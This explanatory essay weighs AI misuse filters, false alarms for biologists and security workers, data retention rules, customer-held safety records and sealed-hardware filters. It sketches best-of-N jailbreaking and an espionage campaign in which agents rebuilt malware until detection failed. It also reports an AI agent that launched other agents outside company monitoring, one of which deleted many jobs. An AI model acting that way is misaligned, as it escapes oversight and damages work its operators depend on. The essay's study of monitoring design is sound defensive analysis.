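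Cybersecurity has easy cases too, such as installing patches and configuring firewalls, but the profession's central tasks are the same as attackers'. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four tiers, from prohibited to benign. The second tier, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges on a system and moving from one machine to the next. A hired tester differs from a criminal in identity and permission, and the text of a request doesn't reliably reveal either. Even the prohibited tier includes things defenders regularly do, such as evading detection software to test it.

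Anthropic therefore relies on indirect signs of who is asking. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their software's source code and attackers usually don't. This is a sensible guess, but it fails for a defender who wants to check a product bought from someone else.

The correct label for a cyber request can also change over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so the right decision depends on what those models can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw just before then would have greatly helped an attacker, but the same answer is no help now that every scanner detects it. Labels on cybersecurity test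 examples therefore go out of date more often than labels on instructions for growing a pathogen.

The claim that cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology does not rest on a direct comparison. Biology may look easier partly because Anthropic has not tried to separate legitimate from harmful requests in the hardest area of biology, professional research, and blocks both.

### What scientists and security workers complain about

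Complaints began within hours of Fable 5's launch. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that researchers, developers and security specialists described many false positives, and that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the filter with standard cancer terminology. Some users suspected that the filter also took their past conversations and profiles into account, but Anthropic had not published enough detail for them to check.

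A small test published under the name seconds0 supports the biologists. Before the August update, the tester gave Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. The filter blocked 43 (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filter blocked every high-school biology question but only 73% of the virology questions, the reverse of what a filter for dangerous knowledge should do. It blocked no mathematics or philosophy questions.

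Anthropic's own figure was much lower. The filter intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*. Both figures can be right, because the filter's errors fall on biologists and cybersecurity professionals, and an average over all users shows little about how often it interrupts them. If 4% of sessions concern biology and the filter interrupts all of those and no others, the average is 4%, most users notice nothing, and biologists can't use the model.

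Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). False alarms can therefore push harmless users toward providers with weaker filters, which attackers can also use.

### Passing flagged requests to a weaker model

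Anthropic's first remedy is to make false alarms less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, and biology requests now go to Opus 5.

How much the user loses depends on the task. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, so the difference between their scores is a rough measure of how much the stricter filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. This gap may overstate the harm from false alarms, because some of the lost tasks may be ones that Anthropic intends to block. Fallback doesn't always work smoothly, either. On one test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the filter was triggered.

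A correctly flagged attacker also gets an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic accepts this because the attacker could have used that model anyway. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers no extra help. This argument holds as long as the weaker model is safe enough to offer widely, which becomes a little less certain with each new generation of weaker models.

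Fallback has a clear privacy advantage because it happens automatically during the exchange, without anyone having to check whether the flag was right. With 5,000 false alarms for every nine or ten real attacks, a company that wanted to judge each flag would have to read thousands of harmless conversations. A company that also wants to find and ban the attacker still has to investigate further.

### Looser filters for verified users

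The other remedy is to verify who the user is. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and organisations that pass can apply for access to Mythos. The rise from 2.4% to 92% in OpenAI's exploit-writing test suggests how much difference such access can make.

Verification works by lowering the share of harmful requests. Suppose it reduces that share tenfold, to one in 10 million. The provider can then use the high threshold from the table above, with 80% recall. In 10 million exchanges, it will miss 0.2 harmful ones on average, compared with 0.5 among ordinary users at the middle threshold. It will also raise 500 false alarms instead of 5,000. This assumes that the person typing is the one who passed the check, because an attacker who steals a verified account also gets the looser filter.

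In return, applicants give up some privacy. For a discounted laboratory plan, Anthropic requires the applicant to be a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, and even that plan offers biologists only Opus-class models. Mythos keeps conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), although Anthropic says that its enterprise safeguards can make the model compatible with zero data retention. The vaccine company from the earlier sections would have to identify itself to the provider and, by default, let the provider store the research the company most wants to protect. With zero data retention, the conversations would not be stored, but the company would still have to identify itself when it applied. Someone who works with several providers may have to apply more than once. Liu,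 in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes applying to Anthropic's cyber programme after enrolling in OpenAI's.

Providers can also block legitimate users because they know too little about them. When the export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody, including the Americans who were still allowed to use it. Checking every user's nationality in advance would have prevented that, but people would then have to prove their citizenship even to get help with a spreadsheet. Verified access programmes also don't yet cover all legitimate researchers. When Mythos 5.1 was released in September 2026, it was available only to a set of US organisations.

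Any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the Cyber Verification Program, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. Because the product limits what the model can do for the user, Anthropic needs to know less about who the user is, but the product still has to read the customer's code.

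## The case for keeping content for a limited time

The filters described so far need a conversation only until they have scored it. Anthropic believes conversations with its strongest models should be kept longer, because some attacks can be detected only when many requests are read together. On 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring 30-day storage of every prompt and answer for the generation of models it calls Mythos-class. The rule applies on its own platform and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

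The rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). According to Anthropic's policy, they could keep ZDR for older models by using separate workspaces, but they had to accept storage to use the new ones. The vaccine company from the earlier sections would have gained little from accepting storage. Fable passes virology questions to a weaker model, but Anthropic would presumably have stored them anyway because the company submitted them to Fable.

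### Attacks that no single request reveals

Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N variations succeeds is

1 − 0.99ᴺ,

which is 63% for 100 variations and 95% for 300. The filter stops 99% of the prompts and the attacker still usually gets an answer. Someone who could see all 300 side by side would recognise the attack at once, although a simple count of refusals might reveal it too if the attacker used only one account.

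OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to spot because many of their steps look harmless. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

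Anthropic's other argument, that keeping customers' content helps protect those same customers, should appeal more to them. An attacker who steals a customer's account or API key (the code that identifies the customer's software to the provider) can use the model against that customer's own systems, staff or clients. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the cybersecurity blog rud.is, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests. The blog calls this a standard argument for keeping logs in any security programme, since alerts on single events miss campaigns. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company usually controls its own security logs, whereas here the provider holds them.

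Anthropic wrote in the risk report that the retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, but that it was essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Anthropic probably believes in the rule, since it expected to lose sales over it, though it could still be wrong about needing it. By April 2026, before the launch, it had also finished an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards.

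### Who may open the stored conversations

Anthropic stores the text, but only approved reviewers can read it, for example after an automated flag. Reviewers cannot suppress or change the log of their access. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Anthropic has loosened its retention wording since June. lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces the original text, in which Anthropic promised that reviewers' tools would prevent them from exporting, copying or downloading anything. Anthropic also allowed longer storage only for legal reasons or when content was part of a safety investigation. The later version omits the promise about tools and allows longer storage after an automated flag alone, although Anthropic's list of covered models still refers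 to an investigation. When misuse is rare, most flags are false, so Anthropic could now keep some harmless conversations for longer than 30 days. Anthropic describes these exceptions as rare.

Eligible Anthropic customers can ask for a record of each time an employee views their content. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each entry gives the time, an identifier for the message, the reviewer's department and a reason, but not the employee's name. Anthropic allows viewing only for a safety or usage-policy investigation or an incident affecting the customer. Entries can arrive up to two business days late. A customer that has logged the identifiers can work out which request the reviewer read. Automated scans produce no entries, so an empty record shows only that no person has looked. The service doesn't cover Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or the chat seats in Claude Enterprise.

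Customers can also hold the encryption key. They create it in their own cloud account, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt the stored content. If a customer disables the key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt that content within about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. A customer could use this to cut off an investigation into its own conduct, so in cases such as confirmed severe harm, Anthropic re-encrypts a copy of the specific content without using the customer's key. The customer receives a record of this but can't make that copy unreadable by disabling its key.

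Anthropic entirely gives up one of the five promises set out earlier, the promise of no storage. It also weakens the promise that no human will read the content, because under ZDR there was normally no stored content for a reviewer to read. With a customer-managed key, it partly keeps the promise of no provider key, since the customer can withdraw access, but Anthropic can decrypt the content while the key is active. Customers lost nothing on the other two promises, no reading during processing and no knowledge of the filter's decision, because ZDR never included them.

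### Searching again after a failure

A provider that stores text can search it again. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, the provider can look for it in the past month's traffic. If a filter was broken, the provider can run a working one over whatever the broken one missed.

Anthropic had to search stored transcripts for misuse in 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology filters were not blocking anything on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the recording of flags, so a company that kept only flags would have had nothing to examine. Anthropic still had the transcripts and searched them with a newer model, Sonnet 5. The search flagged 62 transcripts that didn't come from deliberate attack testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning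 misuse in them, according to rud.is.

This is good evidence for keeping content as well as flags. But it also suggests that 30 days may be too short, because a strict 30-day limit would have left only about the last of those eleven months to search. The case also involved Anthropic's own contractors, whose text is presumably less sensitive than a hospital's or a bank's.

Records helped again in April 2026, when Anthropic used them to investigate a breach they had not revealed. Contractors had obtained an API key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, another of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology filters blocking their requests. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic then used the logs to check what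 the contractors had done.

In another incident, reported by rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but without a monitoring record the company can't confirm this.

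### Telling real misuse from false alarms

Anthropic argues that even as automated review improves, people are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. But the filter in the earlier example raised about 5,000 false alarms for every nine or ten real attacks, far too many for a small group to review.

A second automated stage can shorten the list. Anthropic uses one in the system that monitors its own internal use of AI, where researchers manually review about 50 cases a week. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, thezvi reports, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. If a second stage cut false alarms among the misuse flags by the same factor but lost half of the real attacks, the 5,000 false alarms would shrink to 27 and the 9.5 attacks to about five. Reviewers would read 32 exchanges, of which roughly one in seven would be real attacks.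 That is manageable and far less intrusive than opening thousands of harmless conversations, but the system would miss more attacks.

Each verdict also shows where the filter errs. Anthropic said at the launch that the retained data would help it identify and reduce false positives. When a reviewer clears a biologist's flagged conversation, Anthropic gains an example of real work that the filter misjudged. The vaccine company could benefit if Anthropic examined such examples, but only if it let a reviewer read some of its research. Anthropic promises never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission. Read strictly, this promise lets Anthropic use such conversations to measure a filter's errors or adjust a threshold, but not to train the filter without that permission.

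### Two campaigns and what the records showed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage actor used Claude to automate most of its work. AI agents registered internet domains, set up servers and sent deceptive emails. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the actor's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The human operator mostly stepped in to adjust the workflows.

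Some of these steps, such as registering a domain or configuring a mail server, are ordinary office work. From the planning, reconnaissance and live attacks, Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 target organisations, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. They could hardly have compiled this list without the content of many sessions, because a flag that records only "cyber misuse, high severity" doesn't name the target. The list also matters outside Anthropic, since a ministry can't respond to an attack it doesn't know about.

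The other campaign involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. During several break-ins they stole the victims' AI API keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and one operator continued work on a shop for stolen payment cards. Investigators can use the records to separate the thief's activity from the key owner's and show that the owner was a victim. However, the records evidently did not lead to quick detection, since the key was misused for that long.

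One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. Its requests could look like legitimate security research because some of its work ended in legitimate reports. A reviewer would need to see the extortion as well to recognize that the customer was an attacker.

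These cases support keeping records in general more than they support the June rule. In every cyber case the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the rule does not cover, so Anthropic investigated without it. The rule would help if an attacker reached Fable with a key stolen from a ZDR customer. If the attacker used the same key to reach Opus, ZDR could still apply, and Anthropic would have no stored conversations to examine. It is reasonable for Anthropic to reserve the rule for the models that could do the most damage, but its published cyber cases show that attackers can also do considerable damage with the others.

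Investigators can also learn from studying many cases together. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of Anthropic's investigations by the attackers' techniques, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. They shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual data breach report, so companies that don't use Claude could benefit too.

### What customers objected to

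The first complaint was about contracts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode ZDR agreements companies had already negotiated and offered no opt-out. Customers could avoid it only by staying with an older model. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned professionals in those fields to consider the rule before giving Fable another sensitive document.

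Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through its own cloud, restricted its employees' use of the new models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Banks, health care organisations and law firms had trouble adopting them. Anthropic later acknowledged that many of the companies it consulted understood the security value of retention but had difficulty using models that required it. For example, a bank's security team may want the monitoring, but its lawyers may be unable to approve storing the content.

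In August OpenAI made the same objection without naming Anthropic, arguing that such requirements can conflict with customers' own security duties and with their promises to the people they serve. OpenAI was also trying to win those customers, but that doesn't determine whether the objection is right. The Next Web adds that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and under the separate rules for health and financial records.

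Customers also received conflicting accounts of where their data would go. TomAnthony's *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos* quotes Amazon's June announcement that retained data would leave the security boundary of Amazon's cloud. By July, Anthropic wrote in its policy that data from Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, stays in Amazon's cloud. A customer that chose Bedrock to keep its data with a supplier it had already approved would need to know which account was correct.

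A company that uses a coding agent may send it most of its source code within a month. A thief who broke into the provider's storage could find 30 days of those prompts under the June rule, but should find none under ZDR. A court could also order the provider to keep the content for longer, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. Encryption and access controls make a leak less likely, but immediate deletion removes the risk of a leak from storage.

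Some customers supported the rule. Anthropic's June announcement included endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, and Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's openness about how it handles and retains data. Both companies soon took an interest in arrangements that leave less data with the provider. By August, Databricks was an early tester of OpenAI's alternative. When Anthropic announced in September that customers could store the records themselves, Stripe welcomed the chance to keep its conversation logs in its own Amazon account.

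## The case for leaving the records with the customer

A provider can avoid most of these objections with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), which means scoring each exchange and then discarding it. The provider can still block a single dangerous answer, and nobody can later steal the text, demand it in court or use it for something the customer never agreed to.

Suppose a company sends 10,000 exchanges a day and the provider takes 30 seconds to process each one. If the provider keeps everything for 30 days, a thief who breaks into its storage finds about 300,000 exchanges. If it discards them at once, the thief finds only those in progress, on average

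10,000 × 30 / 86,400 ≈ 3.5,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The thief could stay and copy new traffic as it arrives, but would have to go unnoticed for a month to collect as much.

A deletion schedule gives little protection against a court order. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve its chat logs because they might contain evidence. OpenAI then had to keep conversations even when users deleted them, although those users were not parties to the lawsuit. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose conversations OpenAI did not store. A court could in principle order a provider to start recording, but that is a much bigger demand than telling it to stop deleting.

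### What ordinary ZDR still keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and customers need its approval for ZDR, which leaves their content out of those logs. Even with ZDR, a cache on the machines that run the model can hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours, and a request that runs in the background leaves its answer on disk for about ten minutes. File storage, batch processing and fine-tuning are not eligible for ZDR.

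Under its zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and can store content where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. The classifier results let the provider notice an account that keeps triggering the filter, but not a campaign in which no step produced a flag.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built systems that add a longer memory and leave the text with the customer. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), published by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Eight days later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which uses much the same division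 as OpenAI's system.

### A request through Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began releasing the system to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide. If the vaccine company from the earlier sections used it, a question about its weakened virus would go through these steps:

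1. Before the first request, the company sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. It has to configure the storage so that nothing deletes the safety records early.
2. The question reaches OpenAI's servers, which decrypt it. The usual classifiers score it and the model answers, as under ordinary ZDR.
3. If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or if a sampling rule happens to select it, the system encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the company's storage. The record expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record but no copy of it.
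4. Automated systems later examine related exchanges together, looking for patterns that no single one would reveal.
5. If they find a risk, the company receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

The company can also turn on customer-managed keys, so that OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. Without them, the company protects its records mainly by controlling who can open the storage.

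Step 3 limits what the system can retain. OpenAI gives the example of separate questions about a software weakness and remote access. If neither question looks suspicious enough for a classifier to refer it, only the sampling rule can preserve them. If that rule selected 5% of exchanges at random (an invented figure), the chance of keeping both questions would be 0.05², or one in 400.

Longer campaigns leave more behind. For an attack with n harmless-looking steps, the chance that the sample contains at least two of them is

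1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹,

which is about 9% for ten steps and 96% for a hundred. The system should therefore do much better against an AI agent that works for days than against a person who needs a handful of answers. OpenAI could improve these odds by sampling whole sessions instead of single exchanges, or by referring exchanges on weak suspicion. In exchange for the gaps, the customer has far fewer sensitive records to look after.

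### A request through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Until the system was ready, it gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so for nearly three months some businesses could use those models with neither stored records nor monitoring across requests. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August risk report, which called 30-day retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic may have judged that established companies were unlikely to cause harm in that time, but its reasons for the retention rule included credentials stolen from such companies.

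With the beta, the vaccine company's question takes this path:

1. The company sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
2. The question reaches the servers that run the model, and the usual classifiers score it.
3. The system transfers the question and the answer to the company's storage. According to Help Net Security, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
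4. At intervals, monitoring software scans the stored conversations. It reads a rolling window of recent traffic and looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.
5. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the company's security team. As Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes it, the case lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. It contains none of their text.
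6. The security team uses the identifiers to find the conversations in its own storage, reads them and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also receives an alert but, Metz reports, no access to the related data. The customer must keep its prompts and answers for 30 days, the same period Anthropic required for its own storage in June. Because every exchange is on record, the monitoring software can compare two harmless-looking questions even if a classifier flagged neither, though it may not recognise that they are connected.

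The safeguards also cover AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. A customer would obviously want to know about this, even if it doubts that any employee would misuse the model.

| | Ordinary ZDR | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores exchanges | Not the provider; the customer may keep its own logs | The customer, for 30 days, but only referred and sampled exchanges | The customer, for 30 days |
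| Who holds the keys | There is no stored text to encrypt | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | The customer |
| Where software reads plain text | On the provider's servers, during the request | On the provider's servers, then again in automated review | On the servers that run the model, then again in scheduled scans |
| Who sees flags | The provider | The customer in full, OpenAI in brief | The customer in full, Anthropic in brief |
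| What the provider learns | The classifiers' results | Category and severity of alerts, and an index of stored records | That there is an alert, and monitoring metadata |

The choice of cloud also matters for now. OpenAI's system writes to Amazon's or Microsoft's storage, and the beta of Anthropic's writes to Amazon's or Google's. Anthropic's September plan also included Microsoft's storage. Support for Microsoft Foundry, through which Microsoft sells Claude, is still to come.

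### What the customer takes on

Storage itself should be cheap. If the company in the opening example has 300,000 exchanges on record at 100 kilobytes each, they take up 30 gigabytes, less than many people keep on a phone. Anthropic charges nothing for its safeguards, and Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for its most capable models, told Metz that he expects the cloud fees to be "immaterial".

Staff will cost more. As Help Net Security puts it, the alert queue now belongs to the customer. A large bank already has people who investigate suspicious behaviour and are cleared to read its documents, but a biotech firm with thirty employees may have nobody to read its alerts, and attacks that the monitoring detects would then go uninvestigated.

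When a customer holds the records of its conversations, a court can no longer get them from the provider, but it can order the customer to produce them. Under ordinary ZDR, a company could keep no logs and so have nothing to produce, but either new system requires it to keep some. Convective advises companies to extend their own access controls and retention policies to these records. A company that is likely to be sued might reasonably prefer ordinary ZDR, if its provider still offers that for the model it wants.

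Some customers are software companies that hold other firms' data. Snowflake, which stores data for thousands of businesses, and Factory, which makes coding agents, endorsed Anthropic's design. When such a company uses the safeguards, the records may contain its clients' text. Those clients gain protection from exposure to Anthropic, but they still depend on that company to keep the records safe and let only authorized people open them.

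In return, regulated companies can use models they would otherwise have to avoid. In its endorsement, Wells Fargo says that it keeps the logs and the keys while Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic designed the system with every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. That is good evidence that the system meets banks' needs, but weaker evidence that it catches attackers, because the banks were mainly judging whether they could use it lawfully and safely.

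### When the customer is the suspect

Both systems leave the evidence with an organisation that may be responsible for the misuse. The vaccine company's administrator could be the person trying to make a weapon, or an attacker could have stolen the administrator's password. Either could try to delete the records or withdraw the key. OpenAI's index offers some protection, since a missing record would leave an index entry with no matching record. OpenAI would then know that the record was missing, but not what was in it.

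OpenAI can take back custody of customer content in two ways. Under Private Retention, it can declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Automated systems review the content, and staff can read it only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep and read content that its classifiers flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

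These powers make sense for a provider that can't rely on every customer, but they also make the ZDR promise conditional. A customer that built its compliance programme around OpenAI storing nothing could lose that promise for the model it uses most. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which protects honest customers from a silent change but also warns dishonest ones that OpenAI is about to start keeping their conversations.

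Under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic can store content "to combat misuse or harm", which serves a similar purpose. Under the new safeguards, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the content, so an investigation depends on what the customer reports. That works well if a criminal has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer wants the criminal caught. If the customer is the criminal, Anthropic has only the alert, its metadata and what the customer chooses to tell it.

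### What stops the software from passing the text on

OpenAI and Anthropic promise that their staff cannot read the records, but their software must read them. Software that can read a conversation can also send a copy elsewhere, unless something prevents it.

Customer-managed keys don't prevent this. They keep out anyone who steals only the encrypted files, but once the customer lets the monitoring software decrypt them, the keys don't limit what the software does with the text.

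An audit log of every access to the customer's storage helps somewhat more, because it shows which records the software read and when. Anthropic's scans are short and occasional, so a long read at an unusual hour would stand out. But if the software secretly copied records during an ordinary scan, the log would look the same as it would for the scan alone.

A narrow outgoing channel could protect the text better. Suppose OpenAI's software can send out only one of 20 categories and one of five severities. That makes 100 possible alerts, and each carries at most

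log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

of information. If compressed English takes about one bit per letter, a page of 3,000 letters needs 3,000 bits, so the software would have to send some 450 alerts to smuggle out a single page. A customer that receives a copy of every alert would notice. The calculation holds only if something outside the software enforces the limit. If the same program can also open an ordinary network connection, it can send the whole page at once.

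For some of Anthropic's customers, another company could ensure that only alerts reach Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic writes the monitoring software, but Amazon or Google runs it and could block every connection except the one that carries alerts. Anthropic would then have to hide any text it took out from a company whose cloud business depends on keeping customers' data safe.

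Customers who buy directly from Anthropic have less separation from it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the services on which Anthropic is the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. These services include Anthropic's API, its Claude Platform on Amazon's cloud and one of the two versions on Google Cloud. Two customers who keep their records in the same kind of Amazon storage can therefore have quite different protection against Anthropic, depending on which service they bought.

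In August, OpenAI wrote that its staff cannot read content stored under a customer's keys because they have no copy of those keys. Its later rules for Private Retention exclude human review "unless required by applicable law". If OpenAI's staff cannot decrypt the logs, OpenAI would need the customer's help to comply with a legal demand. The wording may refer only to OpenAI's standing exception for apparent child sexual abuse images. If it covers more, OpenAI must have some way to make the text readable.

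A dishonest provider could already copy customers' text under ordinary ZDR, because its servers read every request in order to answer it, so it wouldn't need access to the customer's storage. An intruder could gain more from that access. Someone who takes over a server under ordinary ZDR sees the traffic that passes through it from then on, while someone who takes over the monitoring software may be able to read the past 30 days of records from every customer it scans.

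Gogia told CBINEWS that such a system is entirely feasible but hard to verify. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues that technical mechanisms such as encryption and isolated hardware give stronger and more easily audited guarantees than policy alone. OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September, and its data rules now refer customers to an appendix of that paper for details on Private Retention. Outside experts can check a published design for mistakes. Customers also need evidence that the program reading their records is the one in the design, which engineers try to provide by running it in sealed hardware.

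## The case for running the filter in sealed hardware

An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer. If the filter runs in one, customers can check before sending any text which program will read it. The filter works as usual because the text is readable inside the enclave.

### What makes an enclave private

On an ordinary server, the operating system manages the memory and can read whatever a program keeps there. Data centres usually also run a hypervisor, software that divides one machine into several virtual ones and can read all their memory. An administrator who controls either can read a prompt while the model is working on it.

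An enclave removes this access. The processor blocks other software from reading the enclave's memory, encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips, or does both. Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that with encryption, the hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only scrambled data. Debugging tools must also be disabled, because an operator could otherwise pause the program and inspect it, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs. Early enclaves held only small, specially written programs, but newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine, so companies can move existing software into them.

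Isolation doesn't tell a customer which program is inside, though. An enclave could just as well protect a program that forwards every prompt to the provider. The hardware therefore measures the software as it loads, by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. When software loads in stages, each stage updates the measurement:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, next piece of software).

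A change to any piece, or to the order of the pieces, gives a different final value.

The processor puts the measurement into an attestation and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. The software also sends a random number for the enclave to include, so that the operator can't reuse an old attestation. Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, so the comparison is only useful if someone independent has read the source code and confirmed that it produces that measurement.

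The customer also needs a private channel to the enclave, since ordinary encryption in transit ends at the provider's servers. The enclave creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. Only the enclave can decrypt what the customer encrypts with that key, because the private key never leaves it.

### A request through a sealed filter

Suppose a provider puts the input classifier, the main model and the output classifier into one enclave, and the vaccine company from the earlier sections asks about its weakened virus:

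1. The company's software requests an attestation, checks it and takes the enclave's public key from it.
2. It encrypts the question with that key. The provider's outer servers check the company's account and forward the question. They see how long it is and when it arrived, but can't read it.
3. The enclave decrypts the question and the input classifier scores it. If the classifier blocks it, the company gets an encrypted refusal. If the classifier sends it to a weaker model, that model must run in an enclave too, or the question would leave the protected area.
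4. The main model writes its answer, and the output classifier can cut it off.
5. The enclave encrypts the answer so that only the company can read it. If a classifier raised a flag, the enclave also sends the provider a category and a severity.
6. The enclave discards the text, unless its designers want it to remember something for later requests.

The provider can act on a flag without reading the question, because its outer servers know which account sent it.

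The narrow channel for alerts suggested in the previous section works only if something enforces its limit. In a sealed filter, the hardware measures the program that enforces the limit, so customers can check that it is running. Xie and colleagues built a channel of this kind for a router, a service that passes requests from coding agents to various AI companies. The program in the enclave exchanges 18 fixed fields with the rest of the server, and none of them can carry text from the conversation or the address of another computer. The code that handles the text is 851 lines long, short enough for an outsider to read in an afternoon. The router adds about six milliseconds per request. The router does no filtering, and the AI company still receives readable text, but a misuse filter could send its flags through a similar channel.

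A provider can run its classifier in the enclave without publishing it and giving attackers a copy to practise on. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the enclave is open to inspection, while the model's weights arrive as encrypted data. A classifier's weights could arrive the same way. They are only numbers that the program multiplies, so they can't open a network connection and can only influence which flag the program sends.

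The customer still can't tell what a secret classifier detects. A dishonest provider could train one to report "cyber misuse, low severity" whenever a document mentions a takeover bid. The customer might notice if it received a copy of every flag.

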